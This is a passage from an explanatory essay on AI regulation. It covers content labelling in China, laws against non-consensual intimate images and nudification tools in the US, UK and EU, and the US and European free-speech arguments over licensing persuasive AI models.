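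China introduced similar rules in September 2025 that put more responsibility on social networks. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden data to the files. Social networks must check for the hidden data and warn viewers, even if they only suspect that a post is AI-generated. This requirement addresses the problem that most platforms didn't act on the hidden data in the *Washington Post*'s Sora video. A user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months.

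Disclosure laws do little to limit persuasion, because a chatbot can change people's views even when they know it is a chatbot. The laws are also hard to enforce against a propagandist who runs an open-weight model abroad.

### Bans on sexual images and the tools that make them

The US Take It Down Act, from May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fabricated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act applies whichever model made the image, including one that was downloaded. It places no duty on the model's developer, and the victim usually has to find the image before requesting its removal.

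In Britain, it has also been a crime since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government added to its Crime and Policing Bill a ban on supplying "nudification" tools.

The final text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits selling an AI system whose purpose is to create nude images without consent. It also prohibits selling a system if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical modification, and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. This is more lenient than the ban Euronews (2026) describes, which would make developers of large models directly responsible if people use their systems to create such images. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, supported a ban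 on the system itself because earlier EU law mainly addressed how the images spread on platforms.

Under this wording, a developer whose filter occasionally fails has not necessarily broken the law. It has to keep up with the best available safeguards and correct observed or reported misuse. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the developer distributed the system, and the regulation cites open-source releases as an example. A company that publishes weights cannot fix every copy, so regulators will probably expect more of it before release and less afterwards.

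The phrase "significant technical modification" matters most for open-weight models. A small change turned off Stable Diffusion's original filter, and a regulator might well consider that change insignificant. Fine-tuning the model on pornography takes more work, so the original developer would have a better defence. In either case, anyone who used the system to make the images would be breaking the law.

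The ban would also not cover many of the pictures that Grok made. It applies to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, and the regulation expressly excludes partly nude images that do neither. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini without her consent is therefore usually outside the ban. British law is somewhat broader, because its definition of an intimate image includes pictures of people wearing only underwear.

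The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives a company like X a strong incentive to comply, but it will have less effect on an anonymous website that can change its name and move abroad.

### Why a licence to persuade is harder to defend

In the United States, a laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the government, and its staff must pass a background check. A scientist who fails the check may still write and argue about Ebola. If the government licensed persuasive models in the same way, it would decide who could use a powerful tool for producing speech, often speech about the government.

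American courts have been hostile to licences of this kind. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled for a union leader who had solicited members in Texas without the organiser's card that state law required. In 1988 it struck down North Carolina's licensing of professional fundraisers, partly because the state could delay a decision indefinitely. Identity checks could also raise legal difficulties. In 1995 the Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

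The US government cannot restrict speech just because it is false. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the constitution protects some lies, because it did not want officials to decide what is true. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Laws against intimate images are easier to defend because they cover a narrow category, protect an identifiable person and do not depend on anyone's political opinions. The EU gives similar reasons for its ban on such images, which it calls a justified and closely tailored limit on free expression.

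These limits apply to governments, so a company can vet its users without violating the US constitution, and OpenAI can forbid campaigning with its products. But if officials pressed a company to exclude particular speakers, the exclusion could still be unconstitutional even if the company agreed to it. A list of approved customers like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol would be much harder to defend if the customers were political campaigns.

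The strongest argument for a licence is that it would regulate a machine and leave people free to speak. Someone without a licence could still write, publish and campaign, with or without a weaker model. A system that can hold a million private conversations at once is also more like a broadcaster than someone handing out leaflets, and the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasters. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, though only by nine votes to eight. Supporters of a licence could add that free speech exists partly so that listeners can make up their own minds, and that covert manipulation prevents this.

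American law also leaves some room for this argument. In a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to require paid lobbyists to register, so it might also uphold a rule requiring operators of large automated campaigns to identify themselves. The comparison with broadcasting is less useful in the United States, because the Court allowed stricter rules for broadcasters on the grounds that radio frequencies are scarce, and declined to extend those rules to the internet.

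This reply supports rules about scale and disclosure that apply equally to every political side. It gives much less support to requiring a licence to use a persuasive model, because the issuer would have to judge which applicants were likely to mislead people. A biosafety official can check an applicant's training and laboratory without asking about their opinions, but the most obvious evidence of a campaign's honesty would be its past political messages.

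Since August 2023, China has required something close to a licence for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering such a service to the public. The same rules forbid content that undermines state power or the socialist system. The state can therefore keep chatbots that criticise the government off the market, as well as manipulative ones.

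Licences for biological design tools could face a free-speech challenge too, since model weights and genetic sequences are information and scientists have a right to publish. A government would have a better answer here because it could point to a specific physical danger, limit the licence to a few tools and judge applicants by their qualifications. It would still need clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and companies could not rely on any of these in June 2026.
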